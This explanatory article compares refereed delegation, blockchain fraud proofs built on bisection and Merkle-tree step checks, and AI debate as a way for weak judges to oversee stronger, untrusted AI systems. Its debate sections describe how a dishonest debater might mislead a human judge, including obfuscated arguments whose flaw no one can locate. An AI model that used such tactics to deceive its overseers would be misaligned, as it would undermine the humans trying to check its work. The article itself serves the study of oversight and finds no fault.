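# Refereed delegation and bisection fraud proofs as working analogues of AI debate

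## What do refereed delegation, fraud proofs and AI debate have in common?

Refereed delegation, fraud proofs and AI debate are three ways for a weak participant to get a correct answer from stronger ones it does not trust. In all three, the weak participant gives work it cannot do itself to two or more parties who can. If their results conflict, it acts as referee and, instead of redoing the work, takes the parties through a fixed procedure whose rules should let the side with the true result win.

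Refereed delegation is a technique from cryptography for using rented computers that might cheat. Fraud proofs do the same job for blockchains, and systems that rely on them already held several billion dollars when *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) described them. AI debate is a proposal for training and supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. With human judges, it has no guarantee comparable to those of the other two.

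### Three disputes

Suppose a laboratory needs the result of a simulation that would take its own computer a year. It pays two unrelated cloud companies to run the same program on the same input. If the results match, the laboratory accepts them, assuming that at least one company is honest. If they differ, it questions both companies about their intermediate results until it finds one small operation on which they disagree, then performs that operation itself. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, gave a protocol of this kind for any efficiently computable function, which guarantees the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. They also built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on live clouds.

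On a blockchain, the referee is a program. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and computation on it is slow and expensive because each of them generally has to execute every transaction. An optimistic rollup moves the computation to a faster system off the main chain. A validator, a participant running the rollup's software, then posts the result to a smart contract, which is a program on the main chain. Suppose one validator posts a result in which an account holds 500 coins, and another posts a counter-claim in which it holds 5. The contract queries the two validators and, at the end of the dispute, executes one instruction. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) lists having the contract repeat the whole computation as the simplest approach, but the rollup exists to avoid doing that. A result that nobody contests within a set period, often a week, becomes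 final.

Ye and colleagues compare the main blockchain to the cloud client with limited resources, and the validators to the powerful, untrusted servers. The laboratory chose its two servers, but a rollup lets anyone become a validator and financially penalizes those who back a claim that the contract later rejects.

In AI debate, a person is the referee. The paper that proposed debate gives the example of someone with only basic mathematics who wants to know whether a proof of several thousand pages is correct. One AI system says it is. Another says it is not, and that the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1729. The first system replies that this lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and the two continue until they disagree about a single inference so simple that the person can check it without understanding the subject. Because the objecting system named the first mistake,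 it cannot drop its objection and move to another page if the argument goes badly.

### The basic terms

Refereed delegation, fraud proofs and AI debate have the same roles under different names. Here a *party* is a powerful, untrusted participant (a server, a validator or a debater), and the *referee* is the weak participant that decides the dispute (a client, a blockchain contract or a human judge).

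An *honest party* follows the protocol and reports what it computed. A well-intentioned validator does not count as honest if a bug makes its software depart from the rollup's specification, and the referee does not need to distinguish bugs from fraud. Every guarantee in refereed delegation and in rollups depends on at least one party being honest in this sense.

The remaining terms describe a computation, such as a program that adds up a list of one million invoices. A *state* is everything the machine holds at one moment, meaning its memory, its registers (the processor's few working slots) and its position in the program. In the invoice example, the state consists of the running total and the place reached in the list. A *step* applies the fixed rule that turns one state into the next, which here means adding one invoice. The *trace* is the whole sequence of states from start to end.

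The rule is deterministic, so two honest parties who run the same program on the same input produce the same trace. If two parties report different totals, their traces agree at the start, where the total is zero, and disagree at the end, so there must be a first step at which they diverge. The referee finds that step by *bisection*, a binary search over the two traces, and settles the dispute by doing only one of the million additions.

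A real machine's state can run to gigabytes, too much to send repeatedly to a weak referee, so the parties send a *state hash* instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and a good one is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. A party that sends a hash is therefore committed to one state and cannot later pass off another as the one it meant. Once bisection has isolated the disputed step, a party supplies a *one-step proof*, the data the referee needs to re-run that step. Bisection and the one-step proof together form a *fraud proof*, a procedure that shows a posted result to be wrong.

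### The 2018 debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). People can teach a machine some tasks by demonstrating them, such as picking up a block. They can teach others that they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip, because they can recognise success. Debate was proposed for tasks that people can neither perform nor tell whether someone else has performed well.

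In AI debate, two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and its purpose is to produce a training signal. Once the systems have learned to play well, a user can ask for the opening answer and skip the debate.

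Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge would initially side with him. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. A debater who switches position halfway, say to Hawaii, loses, because switching concedes that the original answer was not the best. The judge therefore sees only one line of argument rather than every consideration for and against each destination. The debaters choose that line, and each has every reason to make the point most damaging to the other.

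AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, they hope that the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They write that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

The case for AI debate is partly mathematical. The argument models the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. If this judge can only check answers from a single system, it can handle the class of problems known as NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If it referees a debate between two perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, which contains NP and is believed to be much larger. One example is a simulation too long for anyone to replay. Alice states the result after all the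 steps and after half of them, and Bob says which half contains a lie. Alice then states the result at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

This search has the same form as the one the laboratory runs with its two servers, and it has a similar restriction: it works only when the simulation is deterministic. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which is a strong assumption because such a debater can always find the flaw in a false argument, however long the search takes.

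The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a classifier trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. The judge saw only the revealed pixels. With six random pixels, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time; with six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so every move gave the judge a true fact. Statements in an ordinary argument can be false, so the result is weak evidence about debates in natural language.

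Irving and colleagues themselves worried that one debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, without the other pointing it out. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the proposal, adds that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, because of limited ability or bias.

### A short chronology

- **1988 and 1997.** Feige and co-authors, and later Feige and Kilian, study what a weak verifier can learn from two provers when one of them is honest or the two compete. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, describe the resulting model, the refereed game, as a conversation in which one prover argues for "accept" and the other for "reject".
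- **2011.** Canetti and colleagues publish their practical protocol for refereed delegation.
- **About 2017.** TrueBit brings the method to blockchains. *SafeComp* (2020) credits it as the first protocol to explore using a smart contract as the arbiter of disputes about computations. Optimistic rollups later build on the same approach.
- **2018.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose AI debate.
- **2020.** Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report the problem of obfuscated arguments.
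- **2023.** *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives protocols in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to a single faulty step for the judge to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same work, summarises them.

AI debate descends less directly from the earlier work than the dates suggest. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) trace refereed delegation to the work of 1988 and 1997 and note that one of its protocols is now in commercial use, but they treat AI debate as a related field with very different methods and goals. Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand amplification, a scheme in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones for an AI system.

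### The difficulty with debate

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters. They fixed several faults in the rules, then found one they could not fix, the obfuscated argument. This is an argument for a false conclusion that contains an error neither debater can efficiently locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but cannot tell the judge which one.

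If a server misreports the total of a million invoices, its trace contains a wrong step, and an honest opponent can always lead the client to it. The same is true when a validator makes a false claim to a blockchain contract. Why is locating the error enough for the client and the contract, but not always for the judge of a debate?

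## How does a referee find one wrong step in a long computation?

The two-party protocol of Canetti and colleagues works only if the referee reliably carries out a single step correctly. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explicitly assume a trusted network that "correctly performs very small computation tasks" in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, the paper that set out TrueBit. They used Ethereum, a public blockchain, and write that any other universally trusted computer could take its place.

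### The protocol

The dispute starts from the machine's initial state, which nobody contests. This state contains the program and its input, so it determines every later state, and the referee has its hash. Let t be the largest number of steps the program may take. The protocol then runs as follows.

1. Each party runs the program and sends the referee the hash of its final state. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result and stops.
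2. If they differ, the referee notes an interval that runs from step 0 to step t. The parties agree about the state at its left end and disagree about the state at its right end.
3. The referee asks both parties for the hash of their state at the midpoint. If the answers match, the midpoint becomes the new left end. If they differ, it becomes the new right end.
4. The referee repeats this until the interval is one step long. The parties have now given the same hash for the state before that step and different hashes for the state after it.
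5. The referee asks one party, A, for the pieces of memory that the step reads or writes, with a proof that each belongs to the agreed state. The referee re-runs the step and computes the hash of the state that results. If it equals the hash A gave, A wins. Otherwise the other party, B, wins.

The parties may also disagree about when the program finished. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* avoids this problem by defining a finished computation as one whose state no longer changes when the machine takes another step. A program that stops after 900 steps therefore has the same state at every step from 900 to t, and both parties can answer a query about any of them.

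Each hash commits a party to one state, so neither party can later change its answer. A party that stops answering forfeits the dispute.

### A dispute over sixteen steps

Suppose a machine's whole state is one number, x, which starts at 1. At each step the machine multiplies x by 3, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. It runs for 16 steps.

The honest party runs it and reports 74. The cheat runs it correctly as far as state 10, writes 91 where it should have written 90, and carries on from there without further mistakes. It reports 14. From state 8 onwards, the two traces look like this:

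| State | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest party | 44 | 32 | 97 | 90 | 69 | 6 | 19 | 58 | 74 |
| Cheat | 44 | 32 | 97 | 91 | 72 | 15 | 46 | 38 | 14 |

The referee has seen neither row. It knows that both parties start from 1 and that one finishes on 74 and the other on 14. The numbers are small, so the parties can send them without hashing.

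The referee first asks for state 8. Both parties answer 44, so the interval shrinks to steps 8 to 16. For state 12, the honest party answers 69 and the cheat answers 72, which leaves steps 8 to 12. Both answer 97 for state 10, which leaves steps 10 to 12. For state 11, they answer 90 and 91.

The parties now agree that state 10 is 97 and disagree about what follows it. The referee calculates 3 × 97 + 1 = 292, and 292 − 202 = 90. The cheat's 91 is wrong, so the referee accepts 74.

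The referee accepts 74 because the party that reported 14 made a false claim, and because the referee assumes that at least one of the two is honest. It has not checked 74 directly. It has done one multiplication, one addition and one division, and it never asked either party about states 13, 14 and 15. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* likewise explains that a fraud proof lets an honest party disprove a competing result but does not prove a result correct.

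### Why the honest party wins whatever the cheat answers

The cheat in this example made one mistake and then told the referee exactly what it had on record. A cleverer cheat can invent its answers as the search goes along, since the referee cannot see whether it has a trace at all. Here are four ways to defend the same false result of 14.

| What the cheat does | Its answers, in order | Step the search isolates | Cheat's claim | Referee's result |
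|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one mistake and continues from it | state 8: 44; state 12: 72; state 10: 97; state 11: 91 | 10 to 11 | 91 | 90 |
| Agrees with the honest party at every midpoint | state 8: 44; state 12: 69; state 14: 19; state 15: 58 | 15 to 16 | 14 | 74 |
| Invents a number for state 8, then agrees | state 8: 50; state 4: 20; state 6: 83; state 7: 48 | 7 to 8 | 50 | 44 |
| Works backwards from 14 | state 8: 59; state 4: 95; state 2: 55; state 1: 18 | 0 to 1 | 18 | 4 |

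The cheat who works backwards finds a number that would lead to 14, then a number that would lead to that one, and so on down to the start. Every step in the resulting trace is correct, but the trace begins at 73 and the program begins at 1. The referee already knows the starting state, so the cheat cannot change it and has to make a false first step from 1 to 18.

All four cheats lose, for a reason that does not depend on the numbers. After every answer, the agreed state at the left end of the referee's interval is the true state, and the cheat's claim about the right end is false.

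The referee keeps track of an interval of the computation where the cheat's claim is correct at the left end and wrong at the right end. This is true at the start, because the left end is the initial state and the right end is the cheat's wrong result. The referee then asks both parties for the state at the midpoint. The honest party answers correctly because it ran the program. If the cheat gives the same answer, that answer is also correct, so the midpoint becomes the left end. Any other answer is false, so the midpoint becomes the right end. Either way, the cheat's claim is still correct at the left end and wrong at the right end, and the interval is half as long.

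When the interval is down to one step, the parties agree on the true state before it, and the cheat has made a false claim about the state after it. The machine is deterministic, so only one state can follow. The referee computes that state and finds that it matches the honest party's claim.

The referee can then ask either party for the one-step proof. Suppose it asks A. If A is honest, A can supply the data, the referee's result matches A's hash, and A wins. If A is cheating, either its data fail the referee's checks or the referee computes the true hash, which differs from A's. B then wins without proving anything. This is safe as long as one party is honest, but if both are dishonest, the referee could accept a false result from B.

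The argument could fail only at the hash function, because the parties agree on a hash of the state rather than on the state itself. If a cheat could find a second state with the same hash, it could accept the honest party's hash at the left end and then show the referee the second state. The re-run would start from a false state and could produce the cheat's answer. With a 32-byte hash, finding two states with the same hash by brute force takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. Ye and colleagues therefore call the protocol computationally sound, meaning that its guarantee holds against any party that lacks the computing power to break the hash function.

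#### Does the honest party have to find the mistake?

When the referee names a step, the honest party sends its own state at that step. It doesn't need to find its opponent's mistake or know why it happened, and it can win all four disputes above without seeing any of its opponent's answers.

In three of the four disputes, the referee could not have known beforehand which step it would check, because the cheat's answers determine the location. At each query, the cheat's only choice that affects the search is whether to match the honest party. Four queries allow 16 patterns of choices, and each pattern leads to a different one of the 16 steps. The cheat can therefore choose the step at which the referee catches it, but it will be wrong at whichever step it chooses.

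Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich say in *VerSum*, a later system for refereed delegation, that the search finds the first step on which the two servers disagree. That is true if the traces never agree again after they first differ. Otherwise, the search can miss the first disagreement. Suppose a cheat reports a wrong number for states 3 and 4, returns to the true numbers for states 5 to 10, and goes wrong again at state 11. The query at state 8 finds agreement, so the search moves to the right and ends at state 11 without ever checking state 3. The verdict is still correct, because the referee only needs one step where agreement turns into disagreement, and every such step contains a false claim by the cheat.

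### Checking a step without seeing the memory

The sixteen-step machine was easy to referee because its state was a single number. For a real machine, the referee has only a hash of the state when the search ends. To re-run the disputed instruction, it needs the few words of memory that the instruction uses (a word is the machine's basic unit of memory, often eight bytes). It also needs to know that these words come from the agreed state, since a cheat could supply false ones.

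A Merkle tree solves this problem. Suppose a memory has eight words, numbered 0 to 7, and word 5 holds the number x from the example. A party hashes each word to get h0 to h7. It then hashes these in pairs, h0 with h1, h2 with h3 and so on, so that h45 is the hash of h4 followed by h5. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This is the root, M, which serves as the state hash.

```
                        M
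            ┌───────────┴───────────┐
          h0123                   h4567
        ┌───┴───┐               ┌───┴───┐
       h01     h23             h45     h67
      ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐           ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐
     h0   h1 h2   h3         h4   h5 h6   h7
```

Suppose the referee has only M, and party A wants to show that word 5 holds 97. A sends the number 97 along with three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The referee then works its way up the tree:

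1. It hashes 97 and gets h5.
2. It hashes h4 followed by h5 and gets h45.
3. It hashes h45 followed by h67 and gets h4567.
4. It hashes h0123 followed by h4567 and compares the result with M.

If the two match, word 5 is 97. A party that claimed 96 would start from a different hash and could reach the same M only through a hash collision. The address also fixes which side each hash goes on. Word 5 sits to the right of word 4, so h4 comes first in the second calculation, and a party cannot pass off a proof about word 4 as a proof about word 5.

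The three hashes that A sends are the siblings of the nodes on the path from word 5 to the root. The proof contains one hash for each level below the root, which is three for a tree over eight words and thirty for a tree over a billion.

The disputed step replaces 97 with a new number, which the referee itself computes to be 90. The referee then repeats the four calculations with 90 in place of 97 and the same three siblings. This gives the root of a memory in which word 5 holds 90 and the other seven words are unchanged, even though the referee has seen only one of the eight words. The referee compares this root with the hash A gave for the state after the step.

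The referee must check the siblings against the old root before it uses them to compute the new one. If it skipped the check, a cheat could send a false h0123 and so change words 0 to 3 during a legitimate write to word 5.

#### Real instructions

A real processor instruction accesses more than one word of memory. The machine reads its position in the program, fetches the instruction stored there, reads the values to combine, writes the result and moves its position forward. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* calls the one-step proof that covers all these accesses an access log. For each read or write, the log gives the type of access, the address, the word's previous value and the sibling hashes. The referee computes the memory's hash after each entry and checks the next entry against it.

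The referee runs the machine's rule itself, works out which address the machine would use next, and checks that the next log entry has that address and the right type. A cheat therefore gains nothing by sending a genuine word from the wrong place in memory. It cannot send a false result for the instruction either, because the referee calculates every new value itself.

The paper's prototype runs on an emulator (a program that imitates a processor) built for these disputes. In one test, the team used a 248-step program that checks a processor's addition instruction and created 279 dishonest versions of the machine. Some changed a memory word or a register just before or after a particular instruction, and others changed the instruction itself. The dishonest machines could also falsify their access logs to make a false step look valid. One honest party successfully defended the correct result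 against all of them in a single contest. A dispute among so many parties needs additional rules, but each match still ends with the same one-step check.

### What it costs

Write s for the number of words in memory and k for the size of a hash. In the usual notation, where O(...) gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors, the costs in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* are:

- for the referee, O(k log t + k log s);
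- for each party, O(t + ks log t).

The referee's first term comes from the search. Halving an interval of t steps until one step remains takes log₂ t rounds, and in each round the referee receives one hash of size k from each party. The second term comes from the one-step check. An instruction makes a fixed number of reads and writes, and the proof for each read or write contains log₂ s hashes. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, and doubling the memory adds one hash to each proof.

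The largest run in the paper has 10,248,000,888 instructions, which is between 2³³ and 2³⁴, so bisection between two parties would take 34 rounds. If each party sent one 32-byte hash per round, the referee would receive 68 hashes, or 2,176 bytes. If the machine had 8 gigabytes of memory in eight-byte words, each proof about one word would take 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Even if the disputed instruction touched ten words, the referee would read less than 12 kilobytes to settle the dispute.

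#### Why the parties pay more

The parties do most of the computation. The t in their running time comes from executing the program, which they have to do anyway. The search then requires them to return to states in the middle of the run, and restarting from the beginning each time would be wasteful. In the sixteen-step example, a party that restarted for every query would execute 8, 12, 10 and 11 steps, or 41 on top of the original 16.

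A party can avoid most of this recomputation by keeping a copy of its state at the left end of the interval. It runs 8 steps from the start to answer the query about state 8, and saves that state because the parties agree on it. It then runs 4 more steps to reach state 12. The answers there differ, so it goes back to its copy of state 8 and runs 2 steps to state 10, then 1 more to state 11. That makes 15 extra steps instead of 41. For a computation of any length, the extra steps total less than one additional run of the program. Making the copies takes O(s log t) time, which the second term already covers.

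The second term, ks log t, is the work of hashing. A party has to compute a state hash in every round, which in the worst case means hashing the entire memory. For the machine with 8 gigabytes of memory and 34 rounds, that is 272 gigabytes. For a program that uses a lot of memory but runs briefly, hashing can take more computation than running the program.

If the parties agree, they avoid most of this work. Each runs the program once and hashes the final state once, which takes O(t + ks) work, and the referee compares the two hashes.

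*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* measures how much time hashing adds. The ten-billion-instruction program calculates electricity bills for 100 households in an invented energy market. It runs under Linux, unpacks a day of meter readings, checks each household's digital signature and loads the readings into a database. The run took 109 seconds on one processor core, and 250 seconds when the machine also computed a state hash every 2²⁴ steps. The machine computed about 610 hashes because the paper's method for many parties needs them all in advance, while a two-party dispute needs 34.

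One of the dishonest machines in this experiment changed a household's readings immediately after the program had checked the signature. The signature check therefore passed, and every household's bill came out wrong. The referee could still detect the change without understanding electricity bills, because the memory had changed between two consecutive states in a way that no instruction could account for.

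#### Fewer rounds, longer messages

A referee can use fewer rounds by asking for more than one hash at a time. If it asks each party for the hashes of 15 evenly spaced states, it can find two neighbouring points where the parties agree at the first and disagree at the second, which cuts the interval to a sixteenth of its length. The ten billion instructions would then take 9 rounds instead of 34, but the referee would receive 270 hashes instead of 68. This is worthwhile when each round involves a long wait for replies, but not when the referee pays heavily for every byte it reads.

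### Quin and its successors

Canetti and colleagues describe their protocol for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. A single step of a Turing machine is easy to check, but practical software isn't written for one. They therefore adapted the protocol to x86, the instruction set of most personal computers, and their Windows prototype, Quin, uses this version.

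According to van den Hooff and colleagues, Quin can run standard x86 programs and represents the running process's memory as a Merkle tree. A client can therefore delegate existing software without rewriting it. After testing Quin with several parameter settings, Canetti and colleagues concluded that the protocol was practical with the clouds of the time and efficient for both the servers and the client. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), draws the same conclusion. This is the designers' assessment of their own prototype, but the formulas for the client's work also support it, since that work grows only with the logarithm of the program's length and memory. The journal version also contains a one-round protocol without bisection for a narrower class of computations.

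Van den Hooff and colleagues set out to remove a practical weakness in Quin. An x86 program has one large shared memory, and a small change to its input can change every state that follows, so the servers have to rerun the whole program each time the input grows. This is a serious problem for a computation over the Bitcoin blockchain, which gains a new block of transactions about every ten minutes.

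The VerSum system uses a different kind of trace. Its programs consist of functions that depend only on their arguments and have no side effects. The trace lists every function call and every return value. In the paper's example, F(x) = G(x) + H(x), G(x) = 2 × H(2x), and H(x) = x + 1. The trace of F(5) has eight entries.

1. Call F(5)
2. Call G(5)
3. Call H(10)
4. H(10) returns 11
5. G(5) returns 22
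6. Call H(5)
7. H(5) returns 6
8. F(5) returns 28

Suppose a dishonest server claims that G(5) returns 23 and that F(5) therefore returns 29. The client searches for the first entry where the two servers' traces differ, which is the fifth. To check that entry, it runs G(5) itself. It does not have to run H(10), because both servers committed to the answer 11 in the fourth entry. It doubles 11, gets 22 and rejects the dishonest server.

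The bisection is the same as in Quin, but each step is a piece of a program rather than a processor instruction. The client's work therefore depends on how the programmer divides the program. If a function loops a million times without calling another function, the client would have to run the whole loop. The check is quick when functions are small. A server can also reuse the trace of any call it has already made with the same arguments.

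The reuse takes a lot of storage. For a program that lists all the unspent transactions in Bitcoin, a VerSum server turned 14 gigabytes of blocks into about 365 gigabytes of hashed data structures. In return, the server could process a new block within seconds and answer 4,000 client queries per second.

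## What does a second party add, and who guarantees that one is honest?

Refereed delegation needs only one honest party, which is a weak assumption compared with what most other ways of checking rented computation require.

### Four ways to check rented computation

A client can rent a single server without having to trust it by demanding a proof along with the answer. In a protocol that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave in 2008, the client questions the server over many rounds. Kol and Raz write in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014) that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. In other systems the server sends one short cryptographic proof, which is secure as long as the server cannot solve certain very hard problems.

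The server needs extra computation to produce such proofs. In 2017 Teutsch and Reitwießner judged the available systems unsuitable for most real uses. With many of them, checking the proofs saved the client time only if the server ran the same small matrix multiplication thousands of times. More efficient proofs have since made validity rollups possible, which post a cryptographic proof with their results. But the proof still has to cover the whole computation, while a server in refereed delegation proves one step, and only if somebody disputes its answer.

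A client can also rent three servers and accept any answer that two of them agree on. This needs no cryptography or dispute procedure, but two colluding servers can outvote an honest one. Alternatively, the client can question several servers, usually called provers in complexity theory, that cannot communicate with each other and so cannot coordinate their answers. The client must then keep them from communicating, which is hard when the provers are cloud companies with internet connections.

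Refereed delegation still works if all the dishonest servers collude. Suppose four of five servers have agreed on the same false answer. The client picks two servers whose answers conflict, runs a dispute between them and drops the loser. It repeats this until the remaining servers agree. The honest server never loses, so only its answer remains after at most four disputes.

| Arrangement | What the client assumes | What it costs |
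|---|---|---|
| One server with a proof | Nothing about the server's honesty; for short proofs, that it cannot break the cryptography | Much extra work for the server, or many rounds of questions |
| Two or more servers and a dispute procedure | At least one server is honest | One run and some hashing per server, and a short dispute if answers differ |
| Three servers and a vote | At least two servers are honest | Three runs |
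| Several separated provers | The provers cannot communicate | Keeping them apart |

### What a weak referee can decide

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced the refereed game, in which two provers with unlimited computing power compete before a referee that runs in polynomial time. Neither prover can see the messages its opponent exchanges with the referee.

Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that a referee who asks each prover one question, both at the same time, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's length, however long it takes. With polynomially many rounds, the referee can decide exactly the problems in EXP, which a computer can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the input's length. Gutoski and Watrous credit Feige and Kilian with showing that every problem in EXP has such a game, and Koller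 and Megiddo with showing that no problem outside EXP does. In 2004 it was still unknown whether games with a few rounds could decide PSPACE, EXP or something in between.

A single prover can convince a polynomial-time referee of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the known protocols take many rounds. Adding an honest opponent reduces this to one round. With many rounds, an honest opponent lets the referee decide any problem in EXP, which provably contains problems that no polynomial-time computer can solve alone.

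Private messages matter for the EXP result. Irving and colleagues found that their debate game reaches only PSPACE, even with polynomially many rounds, because both debaters see the whole exchange. In a refereed game, the referee can ask one prover a question without the other knowing, then compare their answers.

These theorems guarantee that the prover with the true answer has a winning strategy, but not that anyone will play it or that a prover with ordinary computing power could.

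### One round instead of a search

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum made the one-round game more practical with a protocol for computations that split well into parallel parts. It uses no bisection or hashes. The client sends each server one message, gets one reply from each, and can then tell with high probability which answer is right. Kol and Raz independently found a similar protocol and extended it.

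Their protocol describes the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates arranged in layers, where each gate takes its inputs from the layer below. The protocol works for circuits that are regular enough for a machine with very little memory to generate, and it takes little computation when the circuit has few layers. The client treats the values in each layer as points on a polynomial.

For example, if we keep only remainders after dividing by 101, exactly one polynomial of degree two or less has the values 5, 9 and 2 at 0, 1 and 2. Its value at 10 is 55. If a cheat changes the last value from 2 to 3, the polynomial through the new list has the value 100 at 10. Two different polynomials of degree two or less can agree on at most two points, so a client who secretly picks one of the 101 points at random will notice the change at least 99 times out of 101. This limit holds however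 much computing power the cheat has, whereas a cheat with enough computing power could find two states with the same hash.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol uses this fact one layer at a time. Because each gate depends only on the layer below, the client can turn a claim about one layer's polynomial at a random point into a claim about the polynomial of the layer below at another random point. The last claim is about the input's polynomial. The client already knows the input, so it evaluates this polynomial itself at one random point, in time almost proportional to the input's length.

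With a single server, the client has to reveal its random points one by one, each after the server has answered the previous question. A server that knew the points in advance could construct a false polynomial that passes through the true values at those points, so the protocol needs many rounds. With two servers, Feige and Kilian's technique lets the client ask everything at once. The client hides from each server some of what it sends to the other, so a cheating server's answers must fit points it cannot see.

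Kol and Raz also show how communication falls as rounds are added. For a circuit of depth d with s gates, their r-round protocol exchanges about d^(1/r) bits, times a factor that grows only as a power of log s. Ignoring that factor, a circuit of depth 10,000 needs 10,000 units of communication in one round, 100 in two rounds and 10 in four. The honest servers' work grows polynomially with s, so an ordinary server could in principle do it, whereas the provers in the theorems have unlimited computing power.

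Unlike the one-round protocol, bisection does not depend on the client's questions staying secret. In the sixteen-step example, a cheating party could see every honest answer before giving its own and would still lose. This makes bisection suitable for a blockchain, where everyone can read the contract's messages and the contract cannot keep its random points secret.

### Why nobody checks when errors are rare

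Like Canetti and colleagues, Kol and Raz assume that one of the servers is honest. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory that picks two established companies, but strangers who check results on a rollup must pay for their own electricity and hardware.

Luu and co-authors called the resulting problem the *verifier's dilemma* in 2015. If cheating is rare, checking is almost never profitable, so rational participants stop checking, which makes cheating profitable.

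A rational validator checks results only if false ones are common enough. Suppose checking a result costs the validator C, catching a false one earns R, and letting one through loses L. If a result is false with probability p, the validator gains pR − C on average by checking and loses pL by not checking, so checking pays only if p is greater than C/(R + L). *opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models under a rollup-style dispute system, gives this threshold for its own validators. If checking costs $1 and R + L is $1,000, a rational validator will not check a submitter who cheats less than once in a thousand results. Higher rewards lower the threshold but never bring it to zero.

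Teutsch and Reitwießner reject the assumption that an unpaid honest participant will turn up. They write that someone who contributes computing time without any incentive "most likely does not exist in a large, general purpose, public system." They blame the verifier's dilemma for a temporary split in the Bitcoin ledger in July 2015. Paying people to check doesn't solve the problem, because a checker can take the money without looking. A bounty for errors doesn't either, because people won't look for errors they don't expect to find.

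TrueBit therefore orders the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer in about one task in a thousand, paying it for the wrong answer and penalising it for a right one. Whoever catches the error wins a jackpot. If checking a task costs $1 and one task in a thousand contains a forced error, the jackpot must be worth more than $1,000 to a lone checker, and more still if several checkers may have to share it.

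Such a large prize attracts attackers. A party ordered to make an error could tip off a friend, who would collect the jackpot without checking anything. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system and devote much of the design to protecting it. Critics also doubt that the incentives work. According to *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019), participants in TrueBit's equilibrium should, with a small probability, skip the work and report at random.

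### Paying two servers to distrust each other

Kong and colleagues propose a *minimal refereed mechanism* that doesn't use forced errors. The client gives the same program to two parties, Alice and Bob, who care only about their own profit. Each privately sends the client the answer, the running time and the root of a Merkle tree over the entire trace. If the reports match, the client pays each party the cost of the computation plus a small surplus. If they differ, the client runs a dispute procedure much like bisection, pays the winner a much larger sum and pays the loser nothing.

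The tree root shows that the work was done. Without running the program, Alice could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but she could not guess the root.

Suppose running the program and hashing its trace costs 100, taking part in a dispute costs at most 2, and the surplus is 10. The mechanism sets the payment for matching reports at 110 and the payment for winning a dispute at 224. If both parties work honestly, each makes 10. They could make 110 each by agreeing on an invented report and doing no work. But if Alice expects Bob to send the invented report, she can run the program, win the dispute and make at least 224 − 102 = 122, which is more than 110, so she would break the agreement.

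This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the client benefits when one party betrays the other. Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, both parties run the program honestly in every equilibrium. The client then never has to do more than compare two reports. Earlier schemes built on the same dilemma needed a client who could occasionally run the whole program itself. The parties' work rises by a factor of log S, where S is the memory the program uses, because they must hash the trace as they go.

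The result has limits, some of which Kong and colleagues describe. The theorem covers only cases where each party is already responding as well as possible to the other. Honest work is not always Alice's best response to Bob. If he runs only the first thousand steps and reports what he has, she can run one more and still win the dispute.

The mechanism also fails if Alice and Bob can make binding agreements to share the money. Together they make 220 from an invented report and only 122 if one betrays the other, so they would both prefer a contract that punishes betrayal. The same problem arises if one person secretly owns both servers and collects 220 for no work. The mechanism needs two parties with separate interests, and the client has to establish that itself.

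### Paying validators to run the program

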